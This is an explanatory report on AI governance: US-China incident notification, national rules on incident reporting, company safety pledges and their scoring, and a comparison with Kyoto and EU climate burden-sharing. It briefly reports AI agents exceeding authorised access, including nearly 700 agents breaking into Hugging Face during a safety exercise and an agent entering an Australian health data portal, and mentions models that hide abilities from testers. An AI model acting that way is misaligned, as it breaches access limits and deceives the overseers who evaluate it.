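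Specialists who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA differed on which incidents the arrangement would cover. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggested a warning whenever an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. Washington would have had to tell Beijing under Triolo's rule, but probably not under Chan's unless the economic damage was serious. Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal, is outside the arrangement, so neither government would have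 to notify it under either rule.

EconoTimes, citing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's AI agent accidentally disabled a Chinese power grid, a call from U.S. officials would help only if Chinese officials believed it. They would have more reason to believe it if the two sides had already agreed on what a warning should contain and had exchanged a few warnings about minor incidents.

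Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. This was the most specific result of the meeting, but Bessent's account is the only source for it, and VOA found it in no written statement from the talks. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) says that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, which is an aim for all AI rather than a rule for armies.

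Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but comply with the second. Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments included that one in their written accounts.

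According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, Trump said in Shenzhen that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be a good thing, and when a reporter asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. Two days before the meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue's November round. The leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times, 2026).

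### Why neither government has accepted limits on development

These arrangements do not restrict what companies may build. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and any rules that would destroy the technology's potential, VOA reported. He told Fox News that he would accept reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). He also said that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent cited defence as his reason, blaming Chinese models for AI-based attacks and arguing that the best protection was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

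Bessent's argument is about the case where the United States stops and China does not. In the payoff table for two parties, that is the cell where A restrains itself and gets −2. The argument is much weaker if both stop and each can check on the other. Trump's reasons are harder to address with a joint limit. A ceiling for both countries would still reduce American companies' revenue, and it would let Chinese companies catch up, ending the lead he wants to keep.

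Beijing has been more willing to speak of coordination, but Xi's remarks in Shenzhen included no limit on development either. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and objected to technological monopolies and unilateral measures that hold others back. That is mainly a complaint about American export controls. The same position would also count against any limit that kept China in second place, though not obviously against a limit that applied equally to all countries. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. VOA, which reported his remarks, noted that such competition complicates talks on cooperation. McGuire was giving an American view of Chinese motives, and Chinese officials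 might give a different one.

### How far the shared wording has reached national law

Triolo pointed out that an incident channel depends on domestic law. A government can't warn another about an accident that its own companies never reported, so both would first need rules requiring developers to report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues found that such rules are rare in other countries. Their study covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, none of which hosts a frontier developer.

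Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched gazettes, statute databases and official guidance in each jurisdiction for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original texts and, when a completed search found nothing, recorded that as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law.

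The researchers applied a test much like the five-part one to incident reporting. Under this test, a working duty needs an addressee, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting, and 19 have no such consequence. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence, two in EU law and one that applies to Brazilian courts.

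| Reporting duty | Addressee | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | National authorities | Serious incident | Graduated schedule | Fines |
| **EU AI Act, Article 55, for models with systemic risk** | EU AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| **Brazilian judicial resolution** | A body within the judiciary | Adverse event with generative AI in the courts | 72 hours | Corrective orders |
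| **South Korean guidelines for finance** | Financial supervisor | Incident that could threaten the financial system | "Immediately" | None |

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It fails the researchers' test because it sets no fixed period, and they argue that nobody can breach a duty without a stated deadline. That seems too strict, since a developer that waited six months to report a serious incident would have trouble convincing a court that the delay was not undue. A fixed number of days would still prevent disputes over what counts as undue, and the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that have signed it.

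The study also shows what became of the "credible external evaluations" in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Ninety allow or require self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap. Most name a type of test but don't specify what result would count as a failure. Six of the 136 are in binding law. The researchers count two of those six as applying to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. This seems inconsistent with their abstract, which lists such a duty only in the EU. The paper is a working draft, so the totals may change.

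These counts cover legal texts, not behaviour. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a country without binding AI law can still get companies to comply. The researchers built their categories partly from EU law, which helps explain why the EU does best on them. The study also cannot show that the summits caused any of these rules, since governments might have written them anyway.

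The leaders' support for safety institutes is the most widely adopted wording. Eleven of the jurisdictions now have a body that can evaluate AI models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute runs some of the most thorough tests in the sample, including tests of how much a model adds to what a user could already do. However, it has no statutory mandate, cannot order a company to change a model, and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

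## What AI companies have promised, and whether they did it

Britain's AI Security Institute has depended on company promises from the start. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let it test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given it access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. At Seoul a month later, the British and South Korean governments collected a longer list of promises from more companies.

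### Why governments turned to the developers

Only a developer can test a model while training it, control who has access to it, or decide not to release it. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked frontier companies to publish their safety policies. Its paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* argued that this would show how companies were carrying out earlier promises and help companies learn from one another. Pledges were also quicker than laws because they needed no vote in any legislature, and they could cover companies whose governments might never have signed the same treaty. Ministers probably found it easier to agree on what companies should do than on what their own governments should do.

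The Seoul commitments gave states a supporting role. The government of the country where a company has its headquarters can advise on the company's risk thresholds, evaluate its models, and receive information too sensitive to publish. These provisions apply only "as appropriate", and none is a duty for the government. The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that the home government has joined. The ministers planned to develop shared thresholds but never did, so the companies had none to align theirs with.

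### What each company promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a company policy on how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. The text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight items.

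| Item | What each company undertakes to do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Which risks and which tests |
| **II** | Set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them | Where the thresholds lie |
| **III** | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
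| **IV** | Say what it will do if a model crosses a threshold; not develop or release the model if safeguards can't bring the risk back down | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
| **V** | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to spend |
| **VI** | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Who is in charge |
| **VII** | Publish how it is carrying out items I–VI | What is too sensitive to publish |
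| **VIII** | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Whether they take part |

The duty to publish a framework is more definite than almost anything governments promised at the same summit. It falls on each signatory separately, it had a deadline (the Paris summit in February 2025), and anyone can check whether the document exists. The duty isn't legally binding, but the public can identify the companies that didn't meet it.

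The limits on dangerous models are much less definite, because each company sets its own. Suppose companies A and B each train a model that helps 30% of untrained volunteers complete a difficult step in making a pathogen. A's framework sets the intolerable level at 20%, and B's sets it at 50%. A has to add safeguards or hold the model back, while B can release it, and both have kept the promise they made at Seoul. B could have chosen its figure after seeing the results, since the text lets companies change their approach as long as they explain the change publicly.

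### What the published frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists twelve signatories that had published a framework and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung appear in neither group. All three Chinese signatories are among the six. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined only days before the Paris deadline, but they still hadn't published a framework at the time of the count. Some of the twelve, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had frameworks before the summit, so not all of the frameworks resulted from the pledge.

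The twelve frameworks have similar parts, as intended in the Seoul text, but they differ in which risks they cover. Google DeepMind covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and AI that automates AI research. Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and models that copy themselves because it considers research on these risks too immature. OpenAI, by contrast, tracks several risks from autonomous AI, including models that replicate themselves or hide their abilities from testers. Most companies don't explain why they left a risk out.

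xAI, Elon Musk's company, had wide freedom to change its own thresholds. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded on tests of cyber capabilities. In August, xAI published a final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues do not say why xAI removed them. The draft was not yet a commitment, so xAI may not have broken its word on the thresholds. But they also record that xAI had promised to share its results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results.

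*Silent Revision* (2026) examines whether companies disclose changes to their frameworks, as they promised to at Seoul. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, it announced that it was replacing hard unilateral commitments with more realistic ones, including a promise, now conditional on its lead over competitors, to delay development. The revision also removed a commitment to delete a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The announcement covered this removal only as part of a general class of changes, so readers would have had to compare the two versions to discover it.

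### What a compliance score can show

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI also scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could have raised their scores a great deal just by adopting one another's provisions.

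Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks contain, using a deliberately demanding standard that the companies never agreed to meet. The scores therefore don't show that companies kept 18% of their promises. A company could score 8% and follow its framework fully, or score 34% and ignore it. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in Abu Dhabi that came third.

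The low marks do bear on the Seoul pledge in one respect, because its text says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A promise to stop at a threshold has little force if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

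*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on an earlier set of promises. Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models, reporting their limits and protecting their weights. The Seoul text repeats much of this list as best practices. The paper divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt. A company earned a point for an indicator if the researchers found the company's own public documents, dated no later than the end of 2024, showing that it had done what the indicator describes.

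The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Apple joined only in July 2024, so it had five months to produce evidence. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Membership may not explain their scores, because they were also among the first to sign and large developers may publish more.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. These scores are weak evidence of broken promises, because companies may protect their weights without saying so publicly. They have good reason not to tell potential thieves how they guard their models, and with one exception, the commitments did not require them to publish what they had done. Several of the eleven also mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to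 protect.

Vague wording also makes it hard to judge whether a company kept a pledge. The White House text commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams". One researcher might give a point to any company that has such a team, while another might require that the team can block a release. A company whose team can only give advice would pass only the first test, and the pledge doesn't specify which test to use. Wang and colleagues made such choices openly and consistently, but their scores still measure compliance with their interpretation of the pledges.

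Which company ranks higher can depend on what a rating measures. In the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, Meta gets 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also rates AI companies, gives Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their scoring, which focuses narrowly on explicit commitments, while other ratings also count published safety research and model cards.

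Scores of this kind are most reliable when a company has promised something that outsiders can see, such as publishing a document by a given date. They can also show change over time if the researchers keep the same criteria. Outsiders can't use them to tell whether a company would withhold a profitable model, because that would take access to its tests and internal decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standardised external audits of compliance with the frameworks.

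### The pledges of 2026

Companies made two further sets of promises in 2026, one of which includes outside audits.

| | Seoul commitments | New Delhi commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| **Signatories** | 20 companies from several continents | Leading frontier companies and Indian developers | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia |
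| **Main duties** | Publish a framework; set thresholds and respect them | Share data on AI use; test models in more languages | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| **Deadline** | Paris summit, February 2025 | None reported | Added in December 2026 |
| **Outside check** | Optional | None reported | An auditor that each company chooses |
| **Legal force** | None | None | None |

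The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments have little to do with severe risk. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced them on 19 February 2026, and the Indian signatories include Sarvam and Soket. Companies would share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, LatestLY reported. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, this would help governments make policy on jobs and other issues, and companies would also evaluate their models in more languages and settings. Both steps are useful, and the evaluations could catch a safeguard that works in English but fails in Hindi. However, nothing in the minister's description would require a company to hold back a model.

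Five chief executives and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator would check them again, and an independent board committee would receive both sets of reports. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

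An outside auditor could supply the knowledge that Wang and Stelling lacked, but the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could hire specialists to spend six months trying to break its safeguards, while another could pay a firm to read its documents for a week, and both would have an auditor. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might make audits more consistent. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and adds that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between AI companies to slow development.

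On 3 December 2026 the companies met the administration's AI task force and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company was to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance. The deadlines make it much easier to check whether a company has kept its promises. But the auditors could start work a month before the minimum standards are due, and the public will learn little from the audits if the reports go only to the company's board.

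### The European code and the law behind it

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the duties underlying it are legally binding. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, a class defined mainly by training compute, to assess and limit those risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the code, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance another way.

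Stelling and colleagues list Mistral, a French company, among the six that broke the Seoul promise to publish. The Seoul text sets no penalty for that. But if Mistral offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must tell the regulator how it manages the risk, whether or not it has signed the code, and it can be fined if it doesn't comply. The regulator can also reject a framework whose contents are too weak, whereas under the Seoul commitments each company judges its own.

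European officials will still depend on companies for much of what they know about a model, and the Act applies only to models that companies put on the EU market. Stelling and colleagues say that their criteria resemble some of the code's provisions, so the companies' low scores suggest that many frameworks would have needed substantial work to satisfy the code.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines make it riskier for companies to ignore their frameworks, but also give them a reason to write vague ones. A court can recognise when a company has broken a promise to pause if a model passes a particular test, so a company that promises only to "consider" pausing takes much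 less legal risk. The EU reduces this problem by setting criteria for what a framework must contain.

### Whether voluntary pledges are worth having

Voluntary pledges have advantages. Nobody knew in 2023 what a good safety framework looked like, and a law written then might have fixed the wrong tests in place for years. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and use a similar approach in countries with different legal systems. When one company adopts a strict rule, others also have a harder time claiming that the rule is impractical.

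There is less evidence that companies learn from each other. A framework combining the best existing provisions on governance (who makes decisions and who checks them) would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Other industries already use auditors and risk officers, so a lack of knowledge can't explain much of that gap. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies may have had better practices than they published, but the frameworks don't show that good ideas spread quickly once written down.

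*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition will erode these pledges. Companies alone write the commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them, and they don't have to justify their safety decisions to any outside body. If one company weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow, as in the payoff table for two parties. The only penalty for breaking a pledge is usually bad publicity, which may be enough to make a company publish a document but is much less likely to make it withhold a model that would bring in revenue.

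Wang and colleagues recommend that each voluntary commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to what each company does, so that a company that only uses other developers' models doesn't promise to guard weights it doesn't have. Companies could report on each commitment after six months and say what they changed because of it. The December dates for the White House Accord are a small step in this direction.

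Better wording in the commitments would help only with companies that sign them. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have neither joined the Seoul commitments nor published safety frameworks, so the commitments would not have limited what these two companies could release even if all twenty signatories had fully complied.

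## Climate targets assigned to each country: Kyoto and the European Union

AI companies set their own limits under the Seoul commitments, and the summit declarations set none. By contrast, each developed country in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol accepted a binding limit on its greenhouse gas emissions, with the shared aim of bringing their combined emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels on average over 2008–2012. The European Union then divided its limit among its fifteen members.

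### What Annex B assigned

Annex B of the treaty sets each country's limit as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990, so 92 means an 8% cut and 110 means the country may emit 10% more. *Annex B parties to the Kyoto Protocol* lists 38 countries and the European Community, the legal body through which the EU joined climate treaties at the time.

| Limit (% of base year) | Parties |
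|---|---|
| 92 | European Community and its fifteen members, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Monaco, most of Eastern Europe |
| 93 | United States |
| 94 | Canada, Japan, Hungary, Poland |
| 95 | Croatia |
| 100 | New Zealand, Russia, Ukraine |
| 101 | Norway |
| 108 | Australia |
| 110 | Iceland |

Officials converted a percentage into tonnes by multiplying it by base-year emissions and then by five, the number of years in the period. The fifteen EU members emitted about 4.2 billion tonnes in 1990, so they could emit an average of about 3.87 billion a year, or 19.3 billion over the period. The limit applied to the five-year total, so one cold winter would not put a country in breach.

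Annex B and its related rules settle all five things that a duty must specify, and each party owes its limit to all the others. The collective 5% target is not binding. Depledge (2000), in *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol*, a history written for the UN climate secretariat, records that several developed countries objected to the word "shall" in the sentence on the joint target, and that the secretariat replaced it with "with a view to". A country that kept to its own limit had therefore done all it owed, even if the group fell short.

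### How negotiators arrived at the numbers

Several governments proposed formulas for setting the limits, but negotiators did not use one. Australia wanted weaker targets for countries with fast-growing populations and exports that depended on fossil fuels. Norway and Iceland wanted stricter targets for countries with high incomes and high emissions per head, but weaker ones for those that already used a lot of renewable energy, as they both did. Brazil wanted to divide the cuts according to how much each country had added to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The United States and the EU at first wanted the same percentage for everyone.

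The EU's position was awkward because it planned very different targets for its own members, from a 30% cut to a 40% increase. It argued that agreement had been hard enough to reach among fifteen countries in a union. Australia replied by announcing that the targets under its own scheme would cover the same range.

A Swiss-led group failed to agree on criteria for dividing the emissions cuts. With the Kyoto conference nearly over, its chairman, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, gave governments until the next afternoon to submit their numbers. "It is not going to be an ambitious approach", he warned them. Nobody submitted a new number in time, so he issued his own list, based on earlier offers and what he had heard about each government's limits. The EU had offered a 15% cut and the United States none, so he assigned the EU an 8% cut, roughly halfway. He assigned the United States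 a 5% cut and allowed Iceland a 10% increase because it had a small economy and low starting emissions.

At the final session, delegates handed in revised targets at the podium, and the conference adopted them almost without debate. Only nine differed from Estrada's list. The United States went from a 5% cut to 7%, and Canada, Japan and Norway also accepted stricter limits. Russia and Ukraine went from a 5% cut to none, and Australia, Hungary and Poland also got looser limits. The total cut came to 5.2%, and the drafters wrote "at least 5 per cent" into the treaty.

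Depledge calls the result a form of pledging, in which each country took the target it could agree to. Principles still influenced the outcome. In 1995 governments had agreed that developing countries would take on no new commitments, and Estrada tried to give the large economies comparable cuts. But no common rule tied a country's target to its circumstances, so countries in similar circumstances were not assured of similar targets.

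Estrada had considered adopting only a collective target at Kyoto and dividing it later. Every government he consulted rejected this, saying they could not ratify a treaty without knowing their own targets. This counts against always settling the collective goal first, at least where the shares are costly to meet.

### Europe's three-part formula

The EU came closer to using a formula. *A Triptych sectoral approach to burden differentiation* (Phylipsen, 1998) reports that EU members could not agree on a joint target until they had agreed on how to divide it. The Dutch government, which was about to chair the EU's meetings, asked researchers at Utrecht University for help. *European experiences with burden sharing in climate change* (Phylipsen and Blok, 2013) describes the method they designed.

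The Triptych method was based on the three arguments that governments kept using to ask for easier targets: dependence on heavy industry, dependence on coal, and a low standard of living. It sorted each country's emissions into three matching categories and applied one rule per category to every country. The method is named after a type of painting with three hinged panels.

**Power generation.** The researchers reduced the projected growth in electricity use to allow for better efficiency. They set minimum shares for renewable energy and for plants that produce both heat and power, and maximum shares for coal and oil. They left nuclear power to each government's preference because governments disagreed about it too strongly for a common rule.

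**Energy-intensive industry.** Steelworks, refineries, chemical plants and similar industries sell on international markets, and a strict national limit could put them at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore allowed for growth in output but assumed the same yearly improvement in efficiency in every country. They lacked the data to adjust for existing differences in efficiency, so the rule was harder to meet for countries whose factories were already efficient.

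**Domestic sectors.** Homes, offices, transport, farming and light industry made up the rest. The researchers assumed that emissions per person in these sectors would converge on a common level by 2030, as living standards converged. They took each country's emissions per person in 2010 on that path and multiplied them by its projected population.

The following example uses an invented country, with ten million people and 1990 emissions of 100 million tonnes, to show how the rules work together. Figures are in millions of tonnes unless marked otherwise.

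| Category | 1990 | How the rule applies | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power** | 40 | Demand reaches 60 terawatt-hours: 15 renewable, 24 from coal (1.0 each), 21 from gas (0.4 each) | 32 |
| **Heavy industry** | 20 | Output rises 30%; efficiency improves 1% a year for 20 years | 21 |
| **Domestic** | 40 | 4 tonnes a head, heading for 3 in 2030, so 3.5 in 2010; population 10.5 million | 37 |
| **Total** | 100 | | 90 |

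The country's target is a 10% cut. Under the same rule, a poorer country that started at 2 tonnes per person in the domestic sectors would be rising toward 3, so its allowance for 2010 would be 2.5 tonnes, a 25% increase per person. Only each country's total was meant to become a target, and its government could choose where to make the cuts.

### From the formula to the agreed targets

Phylipsen and Blok intended their results to aid bargaining, not replace it. At workshops with professional facilitators, negotiators examined the results for each country and wrote down anonymously what they thought every other member could reasonably do. The negotiators then asked the Dutch government for a proposal, which it adjusted after talking to each member separately. Phylipsen and Blok say members accepted much stricter targets than they had first offered. The researchers are judging their own method,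 but the published targets show that poorer members got room to grow.

In March 1997, EU ministers offered the rest of the world a 15% cut in EU emissions and agreed on targets for each member. Ringius (1999), in *The European Community and climate protection*, found that those targets would have produced a cut of only about 10%, so no member had agreed to deliver the remaining cut of about five percentage points.

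After Kyoto set the joint cut at 8%, the members agreed on new targets in June 1998. CCAP's *Allocation of Greenhouse Gas Reduction Responsibilities Among and Within the Countries* (1999), a paper by an American policy institute, lists each member's permitted emissions. Its figures are rounded to the nearest million tonnes, so percentages calculated from them can differ by a percentage point from the official ones below.

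| Member | 1990 emissions (million tonnes) | Target of March 1997 | Target of June 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 14 | −30% | −28% |
| Germany | 1,204 | −25% | −21% |
| Denmark | 72 | −25% | −21% |
| Austria | 78 | −25% | −13% |
| United Kingdom | 775 | −10% | −12.5% |
| Belgium | 139 | −10% | −7.5% |
| Italy | 542 | −7% | −6.5% |
| Netherlands | 208 | −10% | −6% |
| Finland | 65 | 0% | 0% |
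| France | 512 | 0% | 0% |
| Sweden | 65 | +5% | +4% |
| Ireland | 57 | +15% | +13% |
| Spain | 302 | +17% | +15% |
| Greece | 104 | +30% | +25% |
| Portugal | 69 | +40% | +27% |

Austria's cut fell by almost half. Britain, Sweden and the four poorest members all got stricter targets, although the total had become easier to meet. Part of the reason may be that Kyoto covered six gases and the 1997 plan only three. But Phylipsen and Blok say that an updated triptych covering the extra gases had little influence on the EU's discussions after Kyoto, which suggests that bargaining mattered more in the second round. In *Differentiation, leaders and fairness*, Ringius (1998) concludes that indicators of this kind can keep a negotiation within manageable bounds but cannot replace it.

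Germany and Britain made the deal possible. By CCAP's figures, Germany was to emit 253 million tonnes less than in 1990 and Britain 97 million less, a combined cut larger than the EU's net cut of 337 million, so the other thirteen members could together emit slightly more than in 1990. Some of the German and British cuts were going to happen anyway, because East German factories had closed after reunification and British power companies were replacing coal with gas.

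### Who is responsible if the joint target is missed

Article 4 of the Kyoto Protocol lets countries meet their limits jointly. If the European Community's fifteen members together kept their emissions within 92% of the 1990 level, all of them complied, even those that exceeded their own shares. If their total was too high, each member was responsible for the level assigned to it in 1998, and the Community was responsible alongside them.

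Suppose that Spain emits 20 million tonnes more than its share, Germany emits 30 million less than its share, and the others are exactly on target. The group meets its joint target, so other parties to the treaty have no complaint. If Germany emits only 10 million less than its share, the group misses the target by 10 million, and only Spain is responsible, for its full excess of 20 million.

Other developed countries worried that the EU might change its membership or its internal targets during the commitment period. For example, if it admitted Eastern European countries whose emissions had collapsed, it could count their spare allowances towards the joint target. Estrada's compromise kept the agreement fixed for the whole period, even if new countries joined the EU.

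Within the EU, the targets also became law. The European Commission (2001) proposed a decision requiring members to take the necessary measures to comply with their assigned levels, and ministers adopted it in 2002. From then on, the Commission could sue a member in the EU's Court of Justice for failing to take those measures.

### The present EU rule: income, cost and trading

The EU no longer divides all its emissions by country. Power stations and heavy industry, two of the three parts of the triptych, now come under a carbon market, where companies trade permits under a single EU-wide cap. The Effort Sharing Regulation of 2018 divides most of the rest among member states, mainly emissions from road transport, buildings, farming, small industry and waste. It originally required these emissions to fall 30% below 2005 levels by 2030, and a revision in 2023 raised that to 40%.

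The EU sets each member's target according to income, measured as gross domestic product (GDP) per person. Richer members must make larger emissions cuts, but the EU can adjust targets for those above its average income if cuts would be unusually expensive for them. National targets for 2030 now range from a 10% cut for Bulgaria to 50% for Denmark, Finland, Germany, Luxembourg and Sweden.

The correction for cost lowered Ireland's 2018 target to a 30% cut, from the 39% it would have been on income alone. The EU made this correction because cattle produce a large part of the emissions that the regulation covers in Ireland, and these are expensive to reduce. When the EU made the overall goal stricter in 2023, Ireland's target rose to 42%. Its covered emissions in 2005 were about 47.7 million tonnes, so its limit for 2030 is 58% of that, or about 27.7 million tonnes.

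GDP per person is also an imperfect measure of what Ireland can afford, because foreign technology and drug companies book large profits there, raising the figure well above what Irish residents earn. Using a formula removes some arguments, but governments still have to agree on its inputs.

Each member has an emissions limit for every year from 2021 to 2030. It can save unused allowances, borrow a limited amount from the following year, and buy from or sell to other members. If Ireland emitted 32 million tonnes in 2030, it would need saved or purchased allowances to cover the 4.3 million tonnes above its limit. If a member still exceeds its limit for a year, the EU adds 108% of the excess to that member's emissions for the next year. The first full compliance check, covering 2021 to 2025, is due in 2027.

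### Who met the Kyoto limits, and how

Thirty-six of the 38 countries with limits in Annex B took part fully. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) lists nine of them that emitted more than their limits in 2008–2012: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. All nine covered the excess through the treaty's trading mechanisms, mainly by buying spare allowances from other countries or credits from projects that reduced emissions abroad, so all 36 complied.

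Together they emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed, but most of this margin came from what negotiators called "hot air". Russia and Ukraine were allowed to emit as much as they had in 1990, but their economies collapsed soon after that year and their emissions fell far below that level. Several other Eastern European countries had similar surpluses. If a country's limit was its 1990 level of 100 million tonnes and its emissions had fallen to 60 million by the late 1990s, it had 40 million to spare without adopting any climate policy. If it sold 5 million of these to Japan, Japan could comply without either country reducing emissions.

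Shishlov and colleagues estimate the hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. They also calculate that participation by the United States and Canada would have reduced the group's margin of 2.4 billion tonnes by 1 billion. Either excluding the hot air or including the two countries would still have left the group within its combined limit. Doing both would have put it about 0.8 billion tonnes over, although the two countries might have emitted less if they had been bound.

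High compliance therefore does not show that the treaty caused large cuts. Shishlov and colleagues did not measure the effect of national climate policies or how much production moved to countries without limits. The recession that began in 2008 also lowered emissions just as the period started. But the assigned limits allowed outsiders to name the nine countries that exceeded them and calculate by how much, which nobody could do for the Bletchley or Seoul declarations.

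### The countries without limits

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for developed countries without new commitments for developing ones. President Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, which had produced about a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

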